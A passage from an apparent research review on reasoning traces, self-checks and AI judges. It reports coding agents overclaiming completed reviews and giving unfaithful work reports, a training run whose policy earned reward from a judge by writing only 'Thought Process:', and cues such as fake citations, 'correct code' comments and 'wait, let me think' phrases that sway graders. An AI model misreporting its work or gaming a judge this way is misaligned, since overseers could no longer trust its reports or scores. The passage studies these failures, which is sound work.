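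Zhao and colleagues call steps with very low scores decorative. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, the share of steps scoring 0.005 or less was nearly 60% for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. When the researchers altered the numbers leading up to one correct self-check, the model did not use the check and gave a wrong answer. A reader who takes "let me double-check" as a sign of care, as AI judges sometimes do, would credit that check even though it had no effect.

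The scores have other possible explanations. A model that can solve a problem from the question alone will score low on every step, and so will a model that spots the altered number and ignores it. The best models now get more than 95% of a standard set of MATH problems right, so many of the steps may be unnecessary. When Zhao and colleagues deleted the lowest-scoring half of Nemotron's steps, its accuracy barely fell, but deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it.

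In another experiment, they adjusted a model's internal activations while it processed a self-check that it would otherwise have ignored. This could make the model use the check to correct its earlier error. The trace already contained the information the model needed. Similarly, the models in Pradhan and Goley's experiment could recognise an impossible interval but did not act on it.

### When a check is worth having

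A check doesn't have to be good to be useful. Yu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, worked out the minimum. Suppose a model gets a step right with probability μ, checks it, keeps it if it passes, and otherwise tries again until an attempt passes. Write *e₋* for the false negative rate, the share of right steps that the check rejects, and *e₊* for the false positive rate. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an accepted step is right is

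μ(1 − e₋) / [μ(1 − e₋) + (1 − μ)e₊]

This is higher than μ exactly when 1 − e₋ is greater than e₊, or in other words when

e₋ + e₊ < 1

So the check only has to pass correct steps more often than incorrect ones. Yu and colleagues prove that the same condition determines whether checking raises accuracy over a whole chain of steps.

A check that meets the condition may still add very little information. For example, a model might be right 70% of the time and use a check that passes 95% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. The error rates add up to 0.05 + 0.85 = 0.90, just under the limit. Out of 1,000 answers, 665 of the 700 right ones pass, as do 255 of the 300 wrong ones. A pass therefore raises the probability of being right from 70% to only about 72% (665 of 920). A failed check is more informative, since only 44% of the answers that fail are right (35 of 80). But failures are rare,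 and the model gives out 255 wrong answers with a truthful statement that it checked them.

This check is weak almost entirely because it passes wrong answers. If it passed every right answer but still passed 85% of the wrong ones, an answer that passed would have a 73% chance of being right. If it passed 95% of the right answers and only 20% of the wrong ones, that chance would be 92%.

Small gains can still add up. If each step of a ten-step problem had the original rates, retrying rejected steps would raise the chance of getting all ten right from 2.8% to 3.9%. That assumes unlimited attempts, each as likely to succeed as the first. In practice, a rejection often means the step is hard for the model, so the next attempt is less likely to be right. Yu and colleagues show that, in that case, a check must reject fewer correct steps to be worthwhile.

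Yu and colleagues tested the theory on very small models, with 1 million to 16 million parameters, that multiplied numbers or solved Sudoku puzzles. A program could grade every step and every check. Checking and retrying raised accuracy on the harder problems in all but the smallest models. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy further in multiplication, but it didn't make the checks better overall. The models rejected fewer right steps but accepted more wrong ones. The researchers think this happened because a needless rejection uses up some of a limited number of attempts, and a model can easily learn to approve more steps. These models use no natural language, so the result may not apply to large models, but it offers one explanation for checks that nearly always confirm the work being checked.

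### Reflection as training material

Reflection also makes traces more useful for training other models. Kang and colleagues took traces in which a model had reached the right answer more than six times and made six versions, cut after the first answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They trained two smaller models on each version, keeping the total amount of text equal. Models trained on the longest traces scored 4.05 points higher than those trained on the shortest, although the longest set covered only about half as many problems. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points, and later corrections for only 0.3. The researchers suggest that a trace with more reflection shows the model several ways to solve the same problem.

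Yu and colleagues similarly found that training their small models to label steps as right or wrong made the models better at multiplication, even when they did no checking during the test.

*LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such demonstrations need to be correct by damaging about 4,600 long mathematical traces in different ways and training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on them.

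| Training traces | Average accuracy on four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 56.7% |
| Correct | 66.3% |
| Ending in wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| Phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |

Traces that ended in wrong answers produced two-thirds of the gain from correct ones, while shuffled traces produced none. Removing the reflective phrases also reduced the gain only slightly, so the model wasn't simply learning to write "wait". It seems to have learned how a long solution proceeds, including how to leave a dead end and try something else. Performance collapsed when every digit was random, which shows that content matters too. A trace with a wrong final answer may also have mostly sound steps, and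 the original model already knew a lot of mathematics.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. The models wrote a log of a standard search algorithm's steps and then the path, so a program could check both. In one version of the training data, each maze came with the log of a different maze. Models trained on these mismatched logs solved about as many mazes as those trained on correct ones, and did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Later reinforcement learning raised the share of correct paths without consistently making the logs more valid.

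The effect of wrong traces varies by task. In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), training on incorrect traces gave the best results on one question-answering dataset, training on correct traces did so on another, and ordinary training beat both on a third. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that traces with wrong final answers, written by a stronger model, can improve mathematical reasoning more than correct traces written by people. One proposed reason is that the stronger model's writing is closer than human writing to what the trained model would produce.

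A correct answer is still good evidence of a valid trace on problems like those in training, but weaker evidence on longer ones. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used grade-school problems whose steps a program can check. At a reasoning depth of 15, 0.5% of correct answers came with an invalid trace. The share rose to 7.5% at a depth of 20 and 31.6% at 23.

### Confidence after writing out reasoning

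After a model reasons its way to an answer, it tends to give that answer a higher probability, even if the answer is wrong. Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven models more than 15,000 questions on 57 subjects. Each model answered once with just a letter and once after reasoning step by step. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen letter in every model, and more for wrong answers than for right ones. That difference may be partly because confidence in right answers was already higher and had less room to rise.

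Fu and colleagues also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. With reasoning, it rose from 0.11 to 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1 8B. For GPT-4o it fell from 0.13 to 0.11, because reasoning also made the model right more often. But on questions that a model answered the same way with and without reasoning, reasoning raised the model's confidence, and calibration error increased in all seven models, including GPT-4o (from 0.07 to 0.09).

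*The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) identifies a likely reason why models that answer questions about images can be confident in wrong answers. The reasoning trace settles the answer before the model writes it, so the answer's probability mostly reflects its agreement with the trace. In one case, a model gave a length as 3 inches when the right answer was 2, and its confidence rose as the trace converged on 3. Sampling ten answers and counting how many agree remained a reliable guide to correctness, and often became more reliable with reasoning.

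The results are more favourable when the measure is calibration, or how closely a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, asked models to state their confidence in words and numbers on a ten-band scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Six reasoning models were better calibrated than their non-reasoning counterparts in 33 of 36 comparisons. On one set of trivia questions, the calibration error was 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and 0.042 for a reasoning model of the same family. The reasoning models' calibration improved as their reasoning traces went on, and worsened when the researchers removed the parts where the models backtracked or considered alternatives.

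The disagreement probably comes from how confidence was measured. A trace that considers alternatives can give a model grounds to state a lower confidence while also making the final wording of the answer highly predictable. The kind of model doesn't explain the disagreement, since Welch and colleagues found an even larger loss of reliability in a model trained to reason.

### Agents that infer success from a partial check

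Coding agents can check their work by running tests, building the program or querying a server. These checks can reveal errors that rereading the trace would miss, but a passing test may cover less than the agent claims.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) classifies 339 false or unsupported claims from real conversations between developers and agents. In every case, the developer had challenged the claim and the agent had then admitted the problem. In 56 cases (16.5%), the agent had inferred that something worked from a real edit, a completed operation or a passed test, but that evidence didn't show that it worked.

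One agent rebuilt a plugin and tested its start-up with a mock client, a stand-in for the real program. The test passed in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that the plugin "should start normally". The user tried it immediately and it hung. The test had not involved the program's actual services, so a plugin that hangs only when it runs with those services would pass every time. The test ran correctly, but it had a very high false positive rate for the agent's claim.

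Other agents applied a genuine result to the wrong thing. One merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done", but it had pushed to the wrong repository. Another reported that a fix was "deployed and healthy" in production when the healthy status belonged to the previous version. Dealing with a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more user messages and nearly 13 minutes of recorded agent time.

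These cases all came from users who noticed a problem, so they can't show how common such claims are. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a separate random sample of 435 work reports and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 (37%). They counted a claim as unfaithful only if the agent's records contradicted it or it went clearly beyond them, so a missing test alone was not enough. The 37% includes errors of every kind, such as miscounted files, so only part of it comes from agents inferring success from a partial check. Independent re-checking against the agent's records can catch many of these claims.

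### Reviews that agents did not finish

Agents also report checks that they never carried out. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs. Each set could fit into every model's working context. The researchers used the agents' recorded actions to see which files they had read, and counted a file as read if the agent had seen at least one line unique to it.

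Even by that lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed a complete review in its final report. In another 27.5%, it didn't mention the gap, although it had been instructed to explain the scope of its review. Together, 80.4% of incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. An AI judge, Claude Opus 4.8, classified the wording of the reports, but it was given the list of unread files and did not have to identify them itself.

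The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that opened every file missed 32% of them, while agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. The false claim doesn't cause the misses, because agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed even more, 77%. But the users of these agents knew that some files still needed attention.

In a further experiment with six models, agents covered more files when they had to delegate parts of the work to other agents. Their reports on incomplete reviews were no more honest, and 83% to 100% of them were still misleading, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues made their five scenarios demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates shouldn't be applied to ordinary tasks.

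### Evidence that agents gather and ignore

In scientific work, checking a hypothesis means running an experiment that could refute it and changing course if it does. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) examined more than 25,000 runs by agents built on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b. The tasks ranged from running molecular simulations to identifying unknown ions in a solution. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled each step of a run's trace by type, such as hypothesis, test, evidence or change of belief, and marked which steps depended on which.

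In 68% of traces, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 53%, it stated a hypothesis but designed no experiment to test it, and this rose to 63% in tasks that depended on forming and testing hypotheses. In 71% of traces the agent never revised a belief, and in 26% it revised one because evidence refuted it. Agents ran several independent tests of the same hypothesis in only 7% of traces.

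Some of these figures are less damaging than they look. An agent whose first hypothesis is right has no reason to revise it, and a routine simulation produces many results that need no response. Ignored evidence was most common in the routine tasks (82%) and least common in the hypothesis-driven ones (60%). The labels also come from one of the three models under study, and a written trace may omit evidence that influenced the answer or include steps that did not. The untested hypotheses are harder to excuse because they were most common in the tasks where testing mattered most.

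Ríos-García and colleagues also had agents continue from part of a successful earlier run. In some routine tasks, one or two good steps improved the results. When identifying ions or working out a molecule's structure, the agents improved only when they received nearly the whole solution.

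## How AI judges respond to signs of authority and care

An AI judge that grades a finished answer often has only the text to evaluate, including any citations, assurances and reflective phrases the writer added. Researchers measure the effect of these cues by adding one to an answer and comparing the verdicts before and after. The effects range from none to the collapse of a training run, and in some tests the cue lowers the score.

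### Citations and expert endorsements

Chen and colleagues reported in *Humans or LLMs as the Judge?* (2024) that AI judges treat even irrelevant references as a mark of quality. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, measured the effect of fake citations on six judges. Each judge chose the better of two answers to a question. A language model then added an invented book, quotation or web address to one of the answers as a source, and the judge chose again. Everything else stayed the same.

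AI judges sometimes give different verdicts on the same comparison because models generate text with some randomness. Ye and colleagues therefore also had each judge repeat its comparisons with nothing added. The difference between how often verdicts changed with the citation and without it roughly measures the citation's effect.

| Judge | Same choice, nothing added | Same choice, fake citation added | Gap in points |
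|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 90.6% | 66.2% | 24.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.5% | 78.7% | 13.8 |
| Qwen2-72B | 90.4% | 77.9% | 12.5 |
| GLM-4 | 88.4% | 79.6% | 8.8 |
| Claude 3.5 | 91.5% | 86.5% | 5.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 85.6% | 84.6% | 1.0 |

GPT-4-Turbo changed about 15% of its choices after the citation appeared, but it also changed about 14% when nothing had been added (first column), so most of those changes can't be attributed to the citation. The citation test used only 150 pairs of answers, so the difference between Claude 3.5's two rates could also be due to chance, but ChatGPT's could not. Invented books and quotations had more influence than invented web addresses.

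In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) tried to exploit this weakness by adding references to a model's answers, but the references lowered its score. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent and the model's score is its win rate. In one version, they added genuine references on the general subject, such as programming or cybersecurity, to the end of every answer. In the other, they chose five to seven references to suit GPT-4's answer to the same question and spread them through the text in academic format. The first change cut the score by 49% and the second by 48%, so a model that won 20% of its comparisons would drop to about 10%. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, often called the citations "unnecessary" and gave them as a reason for marking the answer down.

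The two findings can be reconciled. A judge can take one invented source as support for a claim but see half a dozen loosely related references as padding, and Arena-Hard-Auto's instructions tell the judge to value concise answers. Feuer and colleagues also used only one judge for this test. The rates in the table count every changed choice, including any that went against the answer with citations, so they don't show by themselves that citations helped. The evidence does rule out a general rule that adding references raises a score.

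Strictness about factual accuracy does not explain why GPT-4o-mini marked the citations down. When Feuer and colleagues reversed one important fact in each answer, the score fell by 13%, but when they had the answers rewritten in a sarcastic tone, it fell by 96%. The small penalty for the error is partly defensible. In their example, the error is a single sentence in a page of advice about building a chatbot, and the judge's instructions did ask for a friendly tone. But correctness was the first criterion in those instructions, so a judge that followed them in full would have had to weigh it too.

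An expert's endorsement can reduce accuracy more than a reference can. In *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025) gave five models exam questions with ten options each and inserted a statement in which an authority endorsed a wrong option. Average accuracy fell by 14 percentage points in mathematics, 16 in chemistry, 17 in history and 11 in psychology. In mathematics, DeepSeek-V3 dropped from 60% to 33%, while DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same developer, dropped only from 94% to 91%. A model that can work out the answer relies less on an authority's opinion. R1 lost 17 points in history, where reasoning helps less.

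These models were choosing their own answers, which is not quite the same as grading someone else's. The researchers also ran a test closer to ordinary judging, using pairs of responses that people had already ranked. Adding an authority's endorsement to the worse response barely changed average accuracy on three datasets and raised it by 8 points on the fourth. Wang and colleagues suggest that the claim of expertise prompted the models to check more carefully, but chance is a simpler explanation. GPT-4o's accuracy on the fourth dataset rose from 66% to 80% with the false endorsement, yet it was 76%, 78% and 80% with nothing added in the paper's other experiments.

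### Comments that vouch for the code

Programs make good test material because nothing written about a program changes whether it is correct. Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, collected human-written solutions to beginners' programming contests in five languages. For each language they used 200 problems, each with one solution that had passed the contest's tests and one that had produced wrong answers. They removed all existing comments. The judges were given the problem and the program, but no tests or reference solution, and reasoned step by step before deciding whether the program was correct.

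The researchers then put the comment "correct code" at the top of every program, right or wrong. A comment doesn't affect what a program does. These are the results for Python.

| Judge | Right programs accepted, before and after | Wrong programs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% → 92.2% | 36.9% → 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% → 88.1% | 36.5% → 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% → 82.8% | 19.3% → 34.7% |
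| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% → 83.3% | 16.5% → 41.9% |

The results were similar in the other languages. In C++, Java and JavaScript, the comment raised the share of wrong programs accepted by 9 to 12 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 16 to 19 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Both columns rise, which suggests that the comment made the judges more willing to accept programs but left their ability to tell right programs from wrong ones largely unchanged. This helped judges that had been too strict. On an equal mix of right and wrong Python programs, Llama's overall accuracy rose from 66% to 71% and Claude's from 72% to 74%, while GPT-4o's fell from 74% to 72%. The improvements were accidental, since the same comment appeared on every program and gave no information about which were right. The comment also made a judge's approval less reliable. In the same mix, 77% of the programs Claude accepted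 without the comment were right, compared with 70% of those it accepted with the comment.

Claims of expertise had much less effect. Moon and colleagues wrote ten comments implying that an expert had written the program and added one at random. GPT-4o's acceptance of wrong programs rose by 1 to 4 points in the four languages above, and Claude's changed by less than 2 points in either direction. A comment such as "I'm new to coding" had a larger effect, making Claude accept 9 to 19 points fewer of the right programs. Perhaps a judge can dismiss a claim of expertise as irrelevant but treats "correct code" as a statement about the question it has to decide, or even as a label supplied by whoever set the task.

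AI judges may also give credit for the appearance of effort. Moon and colleagues padded Python programs with working functions that the programs never used, and had Gemini judge them. Adding one such function had no consistent effect across languages and judges, but adding eight raised the share of wrong programs Gemini accepted from 36.5% to 53%. The eight functions also made the programs more than five times as long, and judges are known to favour length, so the experiment can't separate the effect of apparent effort from that of length.

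The researchers also asked Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict. This reduced the effect of the "correct code" comment on wrong programs from about 12 points to 7, but made the judge less accurate on programs with no comment, mainly because it rejected more correct programs. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) found that the same kind of assurance can mislead judges of AI agents that use websites. These judges often accepted the agent's account over the visible record.

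### Phrases that sound like thinking

Wang and colleagues noticed that some models favour the second of two responses. On one dataset, DeepSeek-R1 chose the better response 60% of the time when it came first and 85% when it came second. They also suspected that a reasoning model acting as a judge would be more likely to accept whatever follows a phrase such as "wait" or "let me think", because its own reasoning traces often contain such phrases. When they put "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two responses, the DeepSeek models' preference for the second grew.

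They call this "superficial reflection bias" and attribute it to training on long traces that end in an answer. But DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, showed it too. It also started with a stronger preference than R1 for the second response, judging correctly 39% of the time when the better response came first and 93% when it came second. Wang and colleagues think the two models' training data had something in common. If so, the bias would be specific to one developer's models and not necessarily a result of learning to reason.

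An overlapping group ran a larger experiment on 17 models, including GPT-5, from three developers. In *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) inserted short phrases between the two options, such as "wait wait" or "Let me think," or added passages after both options that argued for the wrong one.

The short phrases lowered accuracy on pairs that people had ranked by preference by 10% to 15% in the worst cases, and on factual questions typically by 2% to 9%. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1 fell from 0.79 to 0.65 on the preference tasks. Reasoning models also changed their choices more often than ordinary models of similar size.

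These losses are hard to interpret because the wrong option always came second. If the phrase pushes the judge towards whatever comes next, it would have raised accuracy had the right option come second, and would have had little average effect had the order been shuffled. Such a judge would still be unreliable, but it would be responding to the phrase's position rather than crediting an answer for careful thought. The phrase belonged to neither option, so the judge had no reason to credit either one for it.

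The longer passages avoid this problem because the researchers shuffled the options. Here the simplest passages did the most harm, such as a single sentence saying that option B is commonly cited and that most experts agree on it. Longer arguments did less harm, and passages full of second thoughts did less still. On the preference tasks, reasoning models kept their original choice only 40% of the time after the short endorsement, compared with 60% after the reflective passage. This is the opposite of what we would expect if judges rewarded the mere look of careful thinking. The short endorsement contains almost no reasoning, and its effect may come from the appeal to experts. Wang and colleagues instead suggest that the self-questioning in a reflective passage weakens its case.

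Ye and colleagues tested another sign of care, a record of revision. Their judges scored an improved answer on its own and then together with its earlier draft. The average score rose slightly for four judges and fell slightly for two. The averages ranged from about 5 to 8, and none changed by more than 0.3 points.

### The training run that learned to write two words

All of these judges received an actual answer along with the cue, but *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) begins with a case in which the cue was the entire answer.

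Researchers were using reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, as the reward model. For each response, the reward model received the question, the correct answer and the response, and replied YES for a reward of 1 or NO for 0. This should be one of the easiest jobs for an AI judge, since it only needs to check whether two answers match.

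During the run, the policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes). After training, the researchers gave the policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with only "Let's solve this problem step by step." Nearly all the remaining responses were similar opening phrases.

The reward model marked about 90% of these responses as correct. To earn as much by giving correct answers, the policy would have had to solve roughly nine questions in ten, which is much harder for a small model than writing two words. Many worked solutions begin with a phrase like this, so the policy probably didn't need to invent anything. It only needed to stop early once, receive a reward, and then stop early more often.

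Zhao and colleagues then tested other judges with ten responses that contain no answer. Six were openings, including "Solution" in four languages, three were punctuation marks, and one was a blank space. They tried each response on every question in five datasets, which cover grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH and AIME), and many other subjects. Every YES is a mistake, so the share of YES verdicts is the false positive rate.

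### How much the judges differed

The paper's summary calls the problem a "widespread failure" and names o1 and Claude 4 among the models affected, but it leaves out much of what the results for "Thought process:" show.

| Dataset | Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on many subjects | 67.0% | 28.9% | 3.4% | 0.5% |
| NaturalReasoning (open-ended questions) | 68.3% | 21.2% | 10.8% | 2.3% |
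| GSM8K | 90.9% | 21.1% | 34.0% | 2.6% |
| MATH | 87.8% | 22.3% | 10.8% | 23.8% |
| AIME | 82.3% | 1.5% | 1.4% | 34.4% |

On the first dataset, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the empty opening more than a hundred times as often as Claude 4 did. On AIME, Claude 4 accepted it in about a third of cases and GPT-4o almost never did, whereas testing on the first dataset alone would have made Claude 4 look safe and GPT-4o look risky. As the summary says, none of these four judges was safe on every dataset. But a developer choosing a judge needs to know its acceptance rate on the kind of question it will grade, which an average over datasets would hide.

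All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table is a poor guide to the rates of judges in use now.

### Why a judge would accept an empty answer

Comparing the opening "Thought process:" with a blank space helps test whether the judges took the words for a sign of careful work, because a blank space gives no such sign. On AIME, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the blank 18% of the time and the opening 82% of the time. On the questions covering many subjects, GPT-4o accepted the blank 9% of the time and the opening 29% of the time. But Claude 4 accepted the blank 56% of the time on AIME and was less likely to accept the opening. Llama 3 70B accepted nearly everything, with or without words.

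So part of the problem is unrelated to procedural cues. Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude 4 sometimes ignored the response it was supposed to grade, solved the question itself, and compared its own solution with the correct answer. If the two matched, it said YES. The researchers suspect that other large models do something similar without writing it down.

To test this, they removed the question from the prompt so the judge couldn't solve it, leaving only the response and the correct answer. Qwen2.5-72B's average false positive rate over the ten empty responses fell from 88% to 0% on GSM8K and from 79% to 3% on MATH. It fell only from 62% to 50% on NaturalReasoning, so the explanation is incomplete. Removing the question is impractical for many open-ended tasks, where the judge needs it to tell whether two differently worded answers mean the same thing.

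The pattern across model sizes loosely fits the same idea. Among Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 and 14 billion parameters had low false positive rates and good judgement, while the 32-billion and 72-billion models accepted more empty responses. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, accepted the fewest, but its verdicts on real answers agreed with GPT-4o's little more often than chance.

Asking the judge to reason first did not reliably reduce false positives. The researchers had Qwen2.5-72B explain its comparison five times and took the majority verdict. Its average false positive rate fell from 51% to 5% on the multi-subject questions, but rose from 88% to 96% on GSM8K. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the average over all five datasets rose from 13% to 40%. With more reasoning, a judge can compare the two answers more thoroughly, but it can also start solving the problem itself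 and stop evaluating the response.

### Training a judge on empty openings

Zhao and colleagues repaired the judge by training it to reject empty openings. They started with an existing collection of 160,000 graded responses, each with its question, the correct answer and a YES or NO label. They drew 20,000 questions from this collection and had GPT-4o-mini write a worked solution to each. They kept only the first sentence of each solution, which typically only restates the task ("To solve the problem, we need to find..."), and labelled it NO. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on all 180,000 examples. None of the ten test responses appeared in the training data.

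The repaired 7-billion-parameter judge accepted 0.1% of the empty responses on average and 2.9% in its worst case. The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 0.8%, with a worst case of 5.4%.

Most of the average improvement came with ordinary training in grading. The original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 12.6%, while a version that other researchers had trained on the 160,000 ordinary examples alone averaged 1.1%, with a worst case of 11.5%. The original model also used a different prompt, which may account for some of the difference. Adding the empty openings to the training data helped most with the worst cases. These are the main concern in reinforcement learning, because a policy has to find only one response that the judge wrongly accepts.

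The repair didn't make the judge reject everything. Five of the researchers voted to set the correct verdicts for 500 real responses, and the repaired 7-billion-parameter judge matched those verdicts about as well as GPT-4o did. On a public test of hard grading cases, it was right 84.4% of the time, versus 82.5% for the version trained without empty openings.

A fixed list of ten responses is still easier for a judge to resist than a policy in training, which keeps trying new ones. More such responses are also fairly easy to find. Zhao and colleagues searched about 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar in meaning to the ones they had, and one they found, "Let's do this step by step," fooled GPT-4o on half of the GSM8K questions. The repair also targets only the openings of solutions. The researchers note that signs of reasoning can also come at the end, as when a model says it has verified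 its work, and they leave those for later study.

### Whether judges admit what moved them

Many AI judges give reasons for their verdicts, and developers can sometimes tell from these reasons that citations had an unwanted influence. Ye and colleagues describe cases in which a judge wrote that it preferred an answer because it cited sources, although the sources were fake. GPT-4o-mini also wrote that it marked answers down for unnecessary references.

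Other cues affect judges' choices without appearing in their explanations. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six AI judges compare pairs of answers and briefly explain each choice. They used 100 pairs of factual explanations written for a general audience and 100 pairs of creative texts. After each answer, they added an invented label about its origin, for example that it dated from 1950 or from 2025. They then swapped the labels without changing the answers, and measured how much the judges' choices changed and how often the explanations mentioned the labels.

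| Judge | Shift from swapping dates, factual | Label mentioned, factual | Shift from swapping dates, creative | Label mentioned, creative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% | 16 points | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 points | 0% | 9 points | 1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 37 points | 0% | 14 points | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37 points | 46% | 31 points | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 32 points | 57% | 29 points | 5% |

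All five favoured the answer labelled as newer. Claude 3 Haiku, the sixth judge, shifted by 71 points on the creative texts and never mentioned the dates.

Labels describing an answer's author swayed judges in the same direction as the authority cues above. On the factual questions, judges tended to prefer answers attributed to an expert over those attributed to an unspecified human, and both over those attributed to a language model. The judges almost never mentioned these labels in their explanations.

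Not every shift is irrational, since a scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, and a judge that can't verify the content has some reason to prefer a recent one. That reason is much weaker for a story. The judges also explained their verdicts in only a sentence or two, so a judge that left something out wasn't necessarily hiding it. But whatever the reason for the omission, anyone who relies on those explanations can miss part of what drove a verdict.

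The contrast with citations may arise because a citation is part of the answer, so a judge can present it as a merit or a fault of the writing. A label about the author or the date is harder to defend as a reason, at least when the judge is told to choose the better text. This would also explain why Gemma and Qwen3 often mentioned the dates for factual answers, where age can matter, but almost never for creative ones.

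Judges can often recognise a cue when asked about it. Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 in a separate prompt whether the material contained anything that might bias a judge, and each correctly identified the planted authority in 84% of cases. But mentioning a cue unprompted does little to stop it from influencing a judge's choices. Qwen3-235B referred to the dates in more than half of its explanations of factual answers, yet swapping the dates still changed its choices about as much as it changed GPT-4o's.

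## How AI judges grade with rubrics and marking schemes

A citation, a comment or an expert's endorsement can sway a judge that gives one overall verdict. A rubric should make this harder, because it replaces that verdict with several narrower checks, each worth a fixed number of points. Mathematical proofs are a good way to test this, since experts can settle whether a proof is valid. Competitions have long graded proofs from 0 to 7 with a *marking scheme*, a rubric written for one problem.

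### How a marking scheme divides up a proof

In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write marking schemes for 145 competition problems. In Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), contestants must prove that a certain kind of polynomial has a root that is not a real number. The scheme for this problem has four checks.

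| What the solution must do | Points |
|---|---|
| Reduce the problem to a simpler case and set it up | 1 |
| Show that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position | 2 |
| Deduce that another polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row | 2 |
| Prove that such a polynomial cannot have roots that are all real and all different | 2 |

The marking scheme adds up the points for each step, even though some steps depend on earlier ones. The deduction about two zeros in a row starts from the shared zero coefficient, so if the argument for that coefficient is wrong, the deduction is unsupported even if its algebra is perfect. The last fact holds for any such polynomial, so a student can fairly earn its two points after an earlier mistake.

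To deal with this, the scheme has extra rules that cap the total at 3 for a solution that stops at the shared coefficient and at 5 for one with a flawed proof of the last fact. It also gives no marks for merely stating a theorem. But a judge can only apply a cap for a flaw if it notices the flaw. Each line of the scheme also describes a step in a correct proof, so a faulty proof with the same outline will contain something that resembles every line.

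### Planted errors, graded with and without the scheme

*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* tests judges on proofs of this kind, using the USAMO 2025 solutions with planted errors described earlier. The most common error was a gap in the logic, followed by a misapplied theorem. Two experts independently graded all 48 solutions, giving the same grade 58% of the time and coming within a point of each other 85% of the time. They then agreed on a single grade for each solution.

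The study covers 20 models. Thirteen graders, counting versions with and without reasoning separately, marked the solutions under two conditions. In one, they received only the problem and the solution. In the other, they also received a correct reference solution and the marking scheme. The researchers measured agreement with the experts by quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼOᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼEᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = (i − j)² / 49

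Here O is how often the experts gave grade *i* and the judge gave grade *j*, and E is how often that would happen by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Because the weights are squared, giving 7 to a proof worth 0 counts as much as 49 errors of one point.

The two experts reached 0.76. The best result for any model was 0.69 with the scheme and 0.53 without it. The table shows eight of the 13 graders, using each one's most frequent grade over 16 attempts. A positive average error means the grader was too generous.

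| Grader | Kappa without scheme | Kappa with scheme | Average error without | Average error with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.49 | 0.65 | −1.08 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.62 | −0.56 | +0.98 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.33 | 0.45 | +1.58 | +1.38 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 0.02 | 0.29 | −3.02 | +2.08 |
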